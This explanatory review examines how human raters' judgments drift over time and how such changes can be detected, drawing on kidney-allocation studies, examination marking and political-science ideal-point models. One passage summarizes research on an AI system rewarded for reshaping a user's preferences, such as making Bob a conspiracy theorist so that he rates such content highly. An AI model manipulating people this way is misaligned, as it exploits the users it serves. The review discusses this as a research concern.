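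All these calculations assume that the judgments are independent, which is optimistic. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking produced between 6 and 36 related comparisons. Judgments by the same person are related too. If each rater supplies 100 judgments, and a model's successes on any two of them have a correlation of 0.01, the developer needs about twice as many judgments as it would if they were independent (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99). Collecting a few judgments from each of many current raters is therefore better than collecting many from each of a few.

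## How much the same raters change their minds

Researchers can measure how much raters change their minds by showing the same people the same cases again. The most detailed evidence comes from *Moral Change or Noise?*, although its participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney rather than rating AI answers.

### Choosing between kidney patients

The researchers recruited 1,410 people for five online sessions, with up to three days between sessions. They analyzed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients. Participants saw eight features of each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes.

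Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In the two hardest, four features favored each patient. The researchers shuffled the features and the patients' positions each time so that participants would not remember their earlier answers.

The first measure, response stability, is how often a participant gave their more common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%. On average, participants gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often on the harder cases.

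These figures overstate how consistent people were. Each participant saw a repeated case six to ten times, and the "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Even someone who flipped a coin would match their usual answer about 62% to 66% of the time. And someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two separate occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

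The second measure, model stability, uses all 60 comparisons. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session. They then had the models predict 10,000 random comparisons and calculated how often the models from two sessions agreed, with a correction for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is 0.70. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak, with a Spearman correlation of −0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. (The paper's text calls the correlation positive, which must be a slip.)

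A low score may reflect fitting error rather than a change of mind, because 60 answers are not many to fit a model on. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) estimated the size of this error in two smaller kidney studies, which analyzed 19 and 52 people over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of comparisons. Models fitted to answers generated by a fixed rule agreed only 88% of the time, so fitting error alone could explain about 12 of the 20 points of disagreement.

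Models of different people agreed 73% to 75% of the time, so participants seemed to agree with themselves only about 6 points more than with other people. The gap would probably be wider with equal amounts of data, because the models of different people used every session's answers, while the models of the same person used one session each.

Many of the changed answers came in close cases. In the larger of the two studies, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on lopsided cases and 86% to 88% of the time on contested ones. They were less consistent when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be indifferent between the two patients, and that this indifference can be stable.

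Random changes of this kind do not make a reward model go out of date, because that happens only if the changes tend to go in one direction. Suppose that 70% of raters lean toward one answer, 30% lean toward the other, and everyone goes against their own leaning 15% of the time. The first answer then gets 64% of the judgments (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15), both this month and next.

### Four types of participant

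To look for such changes, *Moral Change or Noise?* divided participants at the median of each measure, which produced four types.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models across sessions | People | How their choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature they found most important |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Did the same, but started out using more features |
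| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their importance |

The labels are relative, since a split at the median puts about half of any group on the less stable side. The evidence of shifting priorities in the last group is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers added up all the changes since the first session. That total could only rise, even if the changes were random.

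The least stable people were much harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. It made 16 more mistakes per 100 choices for the least stable group than for the most stable one. When they instead trained one language model on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 mistakes per 100, but that model made more mistakes overall. Neither gap shows that a model went out of date, because no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question differently each time.

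For a better test, the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, in batches of ten questions, to see whether its errors increased with time. For the least stable group, the error rate rose significantly when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session, but the rise was not quite significant when it was trained on the second (p = 0.06). The other groups' models got worse more slowly.

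Some of this was probably fatigue. A model trained on the fourth session could only be tested on the fifth, so its errors must have increased over that session's 60 questions. People seldom change their values in 22 minutes, the length of a typical session, but they do get tired or impatient. A newly trained model might have predicted those answers poorly too, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

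The study also provides little evidence about changes over months or years, since the five sessions took a little over eight days on average. The participants were lay people making hypothetical choices. Doctors with real patients might be more consistent, or might change their minds for other reasons. About 70% of the people recruited are missing from the analysis, and they may have been less careful than those who stayed.

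### Asking raters again about AI output

Researchers have rarely asked the same raters to compare the same AI answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to rejudge 75 pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

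If all the other cases were reversals, this is the result we would expect from raters who give their usual answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). That matches the least stable of the kidney cases. But the sample is small, with a margin of error of at least 11 points, and some people may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. In response, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which would also remove many of the close pairs where the majority is most likely to flip.

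Other kinds of judgment may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar pairs of AI responses were, then rescored some of the pairs after a long delay. Their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

The longest gap between ratings was six months, for a single annotator in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) who rated some images twice. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most scores moved by only one level, but the researchers concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. That would be a change in one direction, which a model trained on the first round would not reflect.

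Rating may itself teach people to judge differently. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measures this by having annotators label the same texts before and after the main annotation job.

### Longer records from examination markers

Examination boards have studied paid raters for much longer. *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time* covers a Finnish speaking test from 2009 to 2019, with 104 raters and 59,899 examinees. The raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. The lead examiner and the switch between on-site and remote work could also influence their ratings, which suggests that a new manager can change a pool's standard even if the raters stay. The group's membership also changed over the decade, so the trend doesn't purely reflect individual raters changing their standards.

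Drift can also be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes a 2019 journal article on school tests. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while markers became slightly stricter on short English answers. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a test-scoring company, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

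A uniform change in severity doesn't change the order of the answers, so the changes that matter for a reward model are those that make a marker stricter about some qualities than others. This seems to happen, since essay markers in the same study became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Similarly, *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that reviewers differed mainly on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether a video froze. If a rater gradually becomes less tolerant of long answers but not of factual errors, some of their preferences will reverse.

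To separate a marker's severity from the quality of the work, examiners often use a version of the Rasch model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a pass = candidate's ability − task difficulty − marker's severity

If two markers grade different candidates, a lower average from one marker could mean that the marker is stricter or that the candidates are weaker. The model can separate these explanations only if the markers' assignments overlap. For example, if two markers grade the same 50 scripts and one gives consistently lower marks, the difference has to come from the markers. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores* describes a network of assignments that puts judges, tasks and candidates on one scale.

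*An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model* followed 115 graders who worked on at least two of three rounds of an exam. The candidates were completely different each time, so the shared graders and standardized tasks linked the rounds. This link can show that one grader has changed relative to the others, but not that all of them have changed together. *Reliability of AI Agents* acknowledges the same problem: if both of its reviewers became stricter, the AI agent would appear to have gotten worse. Mixing old scripts into each new batch solves this, because the scripts cannot change. For a reward model, the equivalent is including some of last year's pairs in this year's batches.

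Some drift happens too quickly for yearly checks to catch. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* analyzed five administrations of a clinical exam, and candidates whom examiners scored earlier seemed to gain an advantage. The model in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) allows a rater's severity to depend on how good the previous candidate was. A developer would want to remove such effects, since the order in which answers appear has nothing to do with their quality.

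### Raters under strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that distressing work could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Raters may read about abuse or self-harm while comparing answers, or come to the task after labeling violent content. The paper suggests that prolonged strain could make them favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If so, averaging over more raters would not remove the bias.

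They illustrate this with a simple formula:

observed preference = normal preference + (share of judgments under strain × effect of strain)

If strain affects 20% of judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting answer in those cases, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points. On a pair of answers that would otherwise split raters evenly, the reward model would score the comforting answer 0.12 higher. Training can magnify this difference. For example, if the penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behavior has a weight of 0.1, the odds of the chatbot giving the comforting answer over the other would rise by a factor of about 3.3 (e^(0.12/0.1)).

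The paper's numbers are only illustrations, and it has no data from raters. It draws on reports about content moderators, whose work is often more disturbing than comparing chatbot answers. Its planned pilot would test whether three versions of an open model give unusually validating answers to distressed users but, as the authors say, the pilot could not show that the raters' state caused this. Testing their prediction that the preference grows with exposure would require developers' private records.

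If the same strained raters supply both the training and test judgments, a reward model that has learned their bias will look accurate in ordinary testing. The problem would appear only when conditions changed, perhaps because the developer moved to a contractor with shorter shifts.

### Which changes a reward model should follow

Even a developer who knew exactly how much each rater's judgments had changed would still need to know why they changed before deciding what to do. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that AI should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those from experience and reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those from fatigue. Giving recent judgments more weight would help if the changes were legitimate but do harm if they were arbitrary.

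Many participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer features. They may have been saving effort, in which case their early answers are more trustworthy, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case their later answers are. It is hard to tell which from their choices alone, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons too.

Ghafouri and colleagues would repeat questions to find responses with no real preference behind them. They accept that someone who picks the same answer 75% of the time may have a weak preference worth learning, but they would exclude or downweight responses that vary wildly without a plausible reason. This filter could also remove raters who had learned something between sessions, and it would miss a rater who consistently misunderstood the instructions.

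*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes learning from value change. If people are finding out what they already wanted, an AI system can aim for their better-informed preferences. If their values change through drift or a deliberate choice, the later preferences are no more informed than the earlier ones, so there is no obvious reason to favor them.

The hardest case is when the AI causes the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that a system can be rewarded for changing people if its designers assume preferences are fixed. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. At first Bob hates this and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further theories +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, its total is back to zero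 after the second step and positive from the third.

Using only Bob's initial preferences does not solve the problem. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the developer trained the reward model, the system would do best by keeping him that way, even if he later had doubts. Retraining might not help, because Bob would keep asking for the same content. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them, including these four:

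| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | The system can lock in early preferences |
| The person at each moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Every version of the person that the system could bring about | The system may have to do nothing |

One reply is to make systems plan less far ahead, which leaves them fewer ways to benefit from influencing people. But Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait can work immediately, while the loss of trust it causes appears only over a longer period. Another reply is that fixed preferences are often a good enough approximation. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that 80% to 90% stability may be adequate for low-stakes choices, though not for deciding who gets a kidney. The approximation is reasonable when people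 waver at random, but it does not answer the objection about influence, because Bob's new preferences could be perfectly stable.

The examples in Carroll and colleagues' paper are also toy problems in which the researchers already know how each action changes a person. They show that these failures are possible but don't show that they are common. Carroll and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They argue that people can help friends whose goals change even without a theory of which goals should count, so AI systems may be able to make acceptable compromises too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is more critical of using preferences as the target, because a system could satisfy users either by respecting what they want or by changing it.

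Most of this debate concerns users, but it could also apply to paid raters. Someone who reads thousands of answers from one chatbot might come to like its style, and retraining on their new judgments would reinforce that style. A developer could test for this by asking newcomers from the same population, who have not used the chatbot, to judge the same pairs under the same instructions. If the experienced raters had come to prefer the chatbot's habits and the newcomers did not share that preference, the chatbot's influence would be a plausible explanation. If the experienced raters had instead become better at spotting factual errors, the developer would probably want the reward model to reflect their new judgments.

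## Separating changed raters from changed questions with dynamic ideal-point models

A developer can find out whether raters have changed by showing former and current raters the same pairs of answers. A developer that did not plan for this will have only last year's judgments of last year's answers and this year's judgments of this year's answers, often from different people. Political scientists work with similar records from the US Supreme Court, which hears new cases every year and occasionally gets a new justice.

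A dynamic ideal-point model estimates each judge's position in each year together with the features of each case. Martin and Quinn introduced the standard version for courts in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2002). Their data covered 3,450 non-unanimous cases from 1953 to 1999. Twenty-nine justices served during that time, and at most nine voted on any case.

### From distances to votes

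The model places policies on a line from liberal to conservative. A justice's ideal point, θ, is the position on the line that the justice likes best. In each case, reversing the lower court's decision would put policy at one position, R, and affirming it would put policy at another, A. Martin and Quinn assume that the value of an outcome to a justice falls with the square of its distance from the ideal point:

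value of reversing = −(θ − R)² + noise

value of affirming = −(θ − A)² + noise

The justice votes to reverse if reversing has the higher value. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the difference, z:

z = −(θ − R)² + (θ − A)² + noise

z = −θ² + 2Rθ − R² + θ² − 2Aθ + A² + noise

z = (A² − R²) + 2(R − A)θ + noise

The two θ² terms have canceled, so the squared distances reduce to a straight line:

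z = α + βθ + noise, where α = A² − R² and β = 2(R − A)

Martin and Quinn assume that the noise has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The probability of a vote to reverse is then Φ(α + βθ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This probability is 50% when α + βθ is 0, 84% when it is 1, and 98% when it is 2.

The size of β shows how sharply a case divides liberals from conservatives. If both outcomes are at nearly the same position, β is close to zero and ideology hardly affects the vote. A justice halfway between the two outcomes, at what political scientists call the cutpoint, has a 50% chance of voting either way.

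Nobody observes R, A or θ directly. The researchers estimate α and β for each case, and θ for each justice in each term, from the votes alone. They do not have to decide which votes were liberal. *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn, 2023) explains that any coding of the two sides works if it is consistent within a case. Swapping the sides only reverses the signs of α and β.

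### A moderate justice and a new set of cases

Suppose a justice sides with criminal defendants in 10% of search cases one year and 90% the next. Her views may have changed, or the court may have heard different cases.

In the first year, the lower courts had thrown out evidence because the police had a faulty warrant. Letting those decisions stand would put policy at −1.2, on the liberal side. The alternative, at −0.4, is an exception for police who acted in good faith. The justice's ideal point is 0, so the exception is closer. Since βθ is zero for her, z for a vote on the defendant's side is

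(−0.4)² − (−1.2)² = 0.16 − 1.44 = −1.28, which gives a probability of 10%

In the second year, the lower courts had approved searches with no warrant at all. Upholding them would put policy at 1.2, while siding with the defendant would put it at 0.4. Now the defendant's side is closer to the justice:

1.2² − 0.4² = 1.44 − 0.16 = 1.28, which gives a probability of 90%

We cannot tell from the moderate justice's own votes whether she moved or the cases changed, but her colleagues' votes can help. β is −1.6 in both years. The table shows how often a liberal and a conservative colleague would side with defendants if the cases changed, and how often they would if the cases stayed the same and the moderate justice moved to −1.6.

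| Justice | First year | Second year, if the cases changed | Second year, if only the moderate moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal (ideal point −1) | 63% | Over 99% | 63% |
| Moderate (0 in the first year) | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Conservative (1) | Under 1% | 37% | Under 1% |

The same thing can happen to a rater when a developer releases a new chatbot. Suppose she likes answers of medium length. With the old chatbot, both answers in a pair were usually too short, so she picked the shorter one only 10% of the time. With the new chatbot, both are usually too long, so she picks the shorter one 90% of the time. A reward model that had learned from her old judgments that longer answers are better would now be wrong about most pairs.

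In this case, replacing or retraining the rater would not help. The developer needs judgments of long answers, which the same rater could provide. It can keep her old judgments because they still describe her taste. Meta's AI characters may be a real example, since a model trained on all the data through December predicted September's judgments well.

### What the model adds to Bradley-Terry

The court model carries over to chatbot ratings as follows:

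| Supreme Court | Reward model data |
|---|---|
| Justice | Rater |
| Case | Comparison between two answers |
| Outcomes of reversing and affirming | The two answers |
| Term | Batch or period of data collection |
| Ideal point | The kind of answer a rater likes best |

If the two answers are at positions x₁ and x₂, a rater with ideal point θ gives them scores of −(θ − x₁)² and −(θ − x₂)². The difference between these scores is again α + βθ. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) point out in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* that a different assumption about the noise replaces Φ with a logistic curve:

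P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βθ))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with α + βθ in place of r₁ − r₂. According to *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (Luque and Sosa, 2022), the normal and logistic versions give similar one-dimensional results apart from the units of the scale.

For a rater at θ = 0, the ideal-point model is identical to Bradley-Terry. The difference in scores is α = x₂² − x₁², which is what Bradley-Terry would give if the first answer had a score of −x₁² and the second a score of −x₂². The ideal-point model adds one term, βθ, for the part of the preference that depends on the rater. An ordinary reward model leaves this term out, which is equivalent to giving every rater the same ideal point.

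Almost any rater, whatever their taste, would mark down an answer with an obvious factual error. The model estimates α directly instead of calculating it from the two positions, so α can include a difference in quality that everyone sees.

However, the court model would be difficult to apply directly to reward model data. Up to nine justices vote on the same case, so the model can separate the effect of the case from the effects of the justices' ideal points. If only one rater judges a pair, that pair's α and β can account for the choice whatever the rater's ideal point is. Under Martin and Quinn's starting assumptions, in which α and β are each as likely to be positive as negative, a single vote on a case provides no information about θ.

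Using a separate α and β for each pair would also mean estimating 2.8 million parameters for the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2. A developer could avoid both problems by training a reward model to predict α and β from the text, so that similar pairs share information. The reward model could then also score answers that nobody has judged, whereas the court model cannot score a case before anyone votes on it.

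### Letting ideal points move

Martin and Quinn assume that a justice's ideal point follows a random walk:

θ this term = θ last term + random step

The step is zero on average, and the researchers choose its variance in advance. This assumption is a Bayesian prior, a starting belief that the model combines with the votes. It is a compromise between assuming that justices never change and estimating each term independently.

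Steps in different directions partly cancel out, so the typical total change grows with the square root of the number of terms. Martin and Quinn tried several variances:

| Step variance | Typical change in one term | Typical change over ten terms | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Ideal points cannot change |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.10 | Estimates become fairly flat |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | Several justices still show clear trends |
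| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.00 | Main setting |
| Infinite | No limit | No limit | Each term stands alone |

When ideal points were held constant, most justices were between about −2 and 3. Every justice had the same step variance in the main model except William O. Douglas, who was far to the left and heard few cases near the end of his career. His votes alone were not enough to estimate his position in each term, so his step variance was set to 0.001.

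To see how the step variance affects an estimate, suppose that last year's judgments put a rater at 0, with a variance of 0.05 for the uncertainty. This year's judgments alone would put the rater at 1, with a variance of 0.15. The weight on the new evidence is

(0.05 + step variance) / (0.05 + step variance + 0.15)

With a step variance of 0.1, the weight is one half and the new estimate is 0.5. With a step variance of 0.001 the estimate is 0.25, and with 1 it is 0.88. The full method also updates earlier estimates, so next year's judgments would revise this year's estimate.

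The model's estimates will lag behind a real change of mind if the step variance is too small, and ordinary inconsistency will look like change if it is too large. The kidney-allocation studies had the second problem, because fitting a separate model to each session is equivalent to using an infinite step variance.

A new justice has no previous term to supply a starting point, so Martin and Quinn had to choose one. For 20 of the justices, they used an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For the other nine, they used more specific starting points, such as −2 for Thurgood Marshall and 2.5 for Antonin Scalia, with a variance of 0.1. These nine starting points also set which end of the line was liberal. A new rater's estimate could likewise start at the pool's average and move away from it as judgments came in.

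Letting ideal points move over time improved the fit only slightly. The dynamic model classified 76% of votes correctly, compared with 74% for the model with constant ideal points and 63% for always guessing that the Court would reverse. Martin and Quinn measured accuracy on the same votes they had used to fit the models, so even this small gain is not evidence of better predictions.

### Why votes alone cannot fix the scale

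The colleagues' votes in the earlier example ruled out that only the moderate justice had moved, but not that all three justices had. If they had all moved 1.6 to the left while the cases stayed the same, they would have sided with defendants exactly as often as if the cases had changed.

This is true in general. Take any estimates that fit the votes, add a constant c to every ideal point, and subtract βc from every α, using each case's own β. The model's predictions depend only on α + βθ, which becomes

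(α − βc) + β(θ + c) = α − βc + βθ + βc = α + βθ

The predicted probabilities are the same as before, so no amount of voting data can distinguish the two sets of estimates. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The units are arbitrary too, since doubling every ideal point and halving every β would also leave the predictions unchanged. Within one period, researchers can solve the problem by convention. Clinton and colleagues suggest, for example, fixing the liberal senator Ted Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at 1.

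With two periods, a convention is no longer enough. If a developer replaces all its raters and all its questions, the new ideal points and the new values of α and β do not affect predictions for the old period. We can therefore shift the second period's scale by any constant c and leave the first period's unchanged. The judgments would look the same whether the new raters were more cautious than the old ones or the new answers were less cautious than the old answers.

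The difference matters because the old comparisons remain valid if only the answers changed, but could mislead the reward model if the raters did.

The software would still produce estimates after a complete turnover, and they might look convincing. Martin and Quinn's priors give most new justices a starting mean of 0 and give α and β the same distribution in every year. These assumptions would make both periods appear to share a scale, even though nothing in the votes connected them.

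The assumption about cases can also cause trouble when turnover is partial. Four of the nine justices left between 1969 and 1971, and Martin and Quinn's estimates show the Court moving sharply to the right. Bailey (2021), in *Bridge Ideal Points*, objects that these scores reach a conservative peak around the time the Court legalized abortion and struck down the death penalty. In Bailey's estimates, the Court moved right but was still fairly liberal. It seemed more conservative than it was because the cases before it had become more liberal.

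One solution is to give up on measuring shifts that affect everyone. Clinton and colleagues did this when they studied Jim Jeffords, a senator who left the Republican Party in 2001. They compared 148 votes from before the switch with 349 from after it, and set the Senate's average ideal point to zero in both periods. This let them test whether Jeffords had moved relative to other senators. The method would not help a developer who wants to know whether the whole rater pool has moved, because it assumes the average stayed the same.

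Reward models have an advantage here because they process the text of the answers. If the new chatbot sometimes writes like the old one, those answers should have positions on the scale similar to the old chatbot's, which provides a rough link between the periods. The link is weakest for answers unlike any in the old data, and those are the answers for which a developer most needs it.

### Building a bridge between periods

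Bridging means using people or questions that two periods share to put both on one scale. Suppose that two raters work on both batches of comparisons. The first batch puts them at 0 and 1, and a separate analysis of the second puts them at −0.4 and 0.1. The distance between them has halved, so we multiply the new positions by 2. Adding 0.8 then returns both raters to their old positions:

2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0

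2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 1

The same conversion works for newcomers. A rater at 0.3 on the new scale would be at 1.4 on the old one.

The random walk is a looser form of this. It assumes that a justice who stays will probably move only a little. Two periods with no members in common can still be linked if enough people overlapped in between, though errors can build up along the way.

Ordinary turnover, even a year of it at Mechanical Turk's rate, leaves plenty of raters to bridge the old and new pools. A developer that switches contractors might have none, so it would make sense to have some of the old raters work alongside the new ones for a few weeks.

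Bridging through shared raters fails if those raters change in the same direction. Suppose both shared raters became more cautious by 0.5. The conversion would still put them at 0 and 1, so it would place every newcomer 0.5 too low on the scale of caution, and the model's estimates would wrongly show that the answers had changed. Using more shared raters helps only if they change in different directions.

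Repeated questions avoid this problem, just as old scripts do for exam markers. Legislatures sometimes provide them without planning to. Bailey's data includes 175 votes on which the House and Senate considered identical legislation, which helps put the two chambers on one scale.

The Supreme Court rarely decides the same case twice, but justices comment on earlier cases in their opinions. Bailey collected 2,380 of these comments and treated them as votes. In *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions* (2007), Bailey had already used bridging information to compare justices with presidents and members of Congress. The newer dataset contains more than 42,000 positions that members of Congress took on Supreme Court cases, in places such as legal briefs, public statements and tweets.

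Some votes that are not identical are still useful because their order is clear. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended the act of 1964, so Bailey assumes that its cutpoint is further to the left. A developer could apply the same idea to increasingly dangerous requests. A rater who prefers a refusal when someone asks about picking a lock should also prefer one when someone asks how to break into a particular neighbor's house. Such pairs could help link two periods without repeating any question exactly.

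Even the same question can mean different things at different times. An answer that names the current prime minister may be correct one year and wrong the next. New instructions can also change how raters judge an old pair. Repeating the pair would then show that judgments had changed, but not whether the new raters or the new instructions were responsible.

The shared questions must also relate to the other judgments in the same way for both groups. Esterling, in *Constructing and Repairing our Bridges*, examined attempts to compare members of Congress with expert witnesses at committee hearings. Researchers can give both groups the same survey and use the legislators' answers to learn how survey positions translate into votes:

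voting position = a + b × survey position

The witnesses never vote in Congress, so the usual method assumes that the same a and b apply to them. Esterling found this assumption poor for health care financing. The expert witnesses there differed mainly in how they weighed quality against cost, which had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative.

Similarly, pairs of jokes alone would be a weak bridge between xAI's generalists and specialists. The repeated pairs should cover the same range of subjects as the reward model.

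### More than one kind of preference

Putting all preferences on a single line works fairly well for the Supreme Court. Martin and Quinn cite their earlier finding that about 93% of cases from 1981 to 1985 fit one dimension. A single line is less likely to work for chatbot answers, which differ in length, caution, warmth and accuracy. A rater may be unusually fond of short answers but have average views on caution. If last year's pairs differed mainly in length and this year's differ mainly in caution, a one-dimensional model could show the rater moving toward the middle even though neither preference had changed.

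Placing members of Congress on a single line can be misleading. Between 1950 and about 1980, the main dimension of Nominate, the most widely used set of scores for members, largely reflected party loyalty, and a second dimension reflected divisions over race. Bailey points out that segregationist senators such as James Eastland and Richard Russell look moderate on the first dimension alone.

Adding dimensions makes bridging harder. Clinton and colleagues note that a one-dimensional scale needs two restrictions, while a two-dimensional scale needs six, which researchers can supply by fixing three legislators' positions. A developer who adds dimensions would likewise need more shared raters or questions.

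The researcher also has to decide what a dimension in the model means. Epstein and colleagues describe a study of Estonia's Supreme Court in which the judges divided mainly over the proper scope of constitutional remedies, not along left-right lines. With raters, the main dimension might be how carefully they read. A shift along it would then be a change in the quality of their work more than in what they wanted.

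### Votes that do not reflect preferences

The spatial model assumes that people vote for the outcome they prefer. Martin and Quinn acknowledge that justices may vote strategically, in which case an estimated ideal point summarizes their behavior and not necessarily what they believe. Raters also have reasons to choose an answer they don't prefer, for example if they expect a supervisor to check their work against the guidelines.

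A pressure that affects a whole group is especially hard to detect. If party leaders push their members to vote a certain way, the ordinary model will treat the result as a difference in ideology, which makes the parties look further apart than they are. Clinton and colleagues show how to add a term to the model for each vote, applied only to one party's members. This term can measure only the difference between the pressures on the two parties, not the pressure on each. For raters, a similar term could represent one contractor's instructions, with the same limitation.

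Individual protest votes cause a different error. In November 2021, six left-wing Democrats known as "the Squad" voted with conservative Republicans against an infrastructure bill because they wanted more progressive spending. A one-dimensional model cannot represent the two groups' opposite reasons for voting no. Partly because of such votes, Nominate ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the 2019–2020 House.

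Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025) address this in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* by adding a correction, γ, for individual votes:

P(yes) = Φ(α + βθ + γ)

The method applies a fixed penalty for each nonzero correction, so the correction is zero for most votes. It is nonzero only when a vote differs enough from the prediction based on the rest of the legislator's record. With this change, Ocasio-Cortez's estimated position moved to the progressive wing of her party.

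A similar correction could reduce the influence of raters who click the wrong button or misread a question. But it could also hide the start of a real change, since the first few judgments that reflect a new opinion will look like exceptions too. Seo and colleagues' model gives each legislator a single fixed ideal point, so it can't be used to distinguish a trend from a run of unrelated exceptions. A developer could look at when the exceptions happened, since mistakes should be scattered through a rater's record, while a change of mind should produce exceptions that continue after a certain date.

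### Sudden changes and smooth ones

A random walk with a small step variance spreads a sudden change over several terms. Ho and Morse (2017), in *New Measurement Technologies*, faced this problem with Justice Robert Jackson, who left the Court for a year to serve as the chief US prosecutor at Nuremberg. Scholars had long disagreed about whether Nuremberg changed him. Ho and Morse gave Jackson separate ideal points for the years before and after the trial, and found that he had moved to the right.

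In their first analysis, they held the other justices' ideal points constant and used those justices as the bridge. In a second analysis, they let every justice's ideal point move and gave Jackson separate trends before and after Nuremberg. They chose how smoothly the ideal points could move by checking that the results for the other justices matched accepted opinion. This check is reasonable for justices whom scholars have studied for decades, but there is no accepted opinion about anonymous raters to check against.

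When developers know the date of a possible break, such as a change in the instructions or the arrival of a new manager, they can let every rater's ideal point jump on that date. If all the ideal points jump together, though, the identification problem returns, and developers can rule out the new answers as the cause only by using pairs from before the change.

In *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025) criticize the random walk for a different reason, which is that its uncertainty grows with every step. With Martin and Quinn's main setting, the prior variance is 1 before a justice's first term and 4 after 30 terms. Chen and colleagues argue that this can produce extreme scores for justices late in their careers.

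Their alternative is a Gaussian process, which specifies how strongly a person's positions at any two times are correlated. The prior variance is the same in every period, and the correlation falls as the time between positions grows. With the setting from their simulations, the correlation is 0.97 between neighboring periods, 0.52 after five periods and 0.14 after ten. Their model also drops the assumption that support for one side must rise or fall steadily along the scale, so it can represent a vote in which both extremes oppose the middle.

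In a simulation with 100 people answering ten yes-or-no questions in each of ten periods, the new model predicted 79.4% of held-out answers, while a random-walk model predicted 75.1%. The test favored the new model because Chen and colleagues generated the data from the same kind of Gaussian process that their model assumes.

They also tried to forecast real answers to a survey that had repeatedly asked the same Americans about the economy. The models estimated each person's outlook from earlier answers and projected it forward to a later date. They used the answers that 80% of respondents gave at that date to estimate how people were responding to each question, then predicted the answers of the other 20%.

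| How far ahead | Gaussian process | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 59.7% | 57.3% |
| 6 months | 66.5% | 60.4% |
| 12 months | 57.2% | 53.8% |

The Gaussian process was more accurate each time. Both models were more accurate at six months than at one, probably because some months' answers were easier to predict than others.

The two models make very different predictions about someone who returns after a long absence. Suppose a rater's only known position is 2, and the rater comes back ten periods later. The random walk's estimate is still 2, with more uncertainty. The Gaussian process's estimate, with the simulation's setting, is about 0.28, close to the average person. A developer would want the first model if raters mostly keep their old preferences and the second if those preferences fade.

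## How quickly models of legislators and judges went out of date

An ideal-point model describes votes that people have already cast. To find out how long it stays useful, researchers need to predict later votes on new questions. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2018) did this for the US Congress in *Party Matters*, whereas earlier researchers who predicted votes from bill text had trained and tested their models within a single two-year session.

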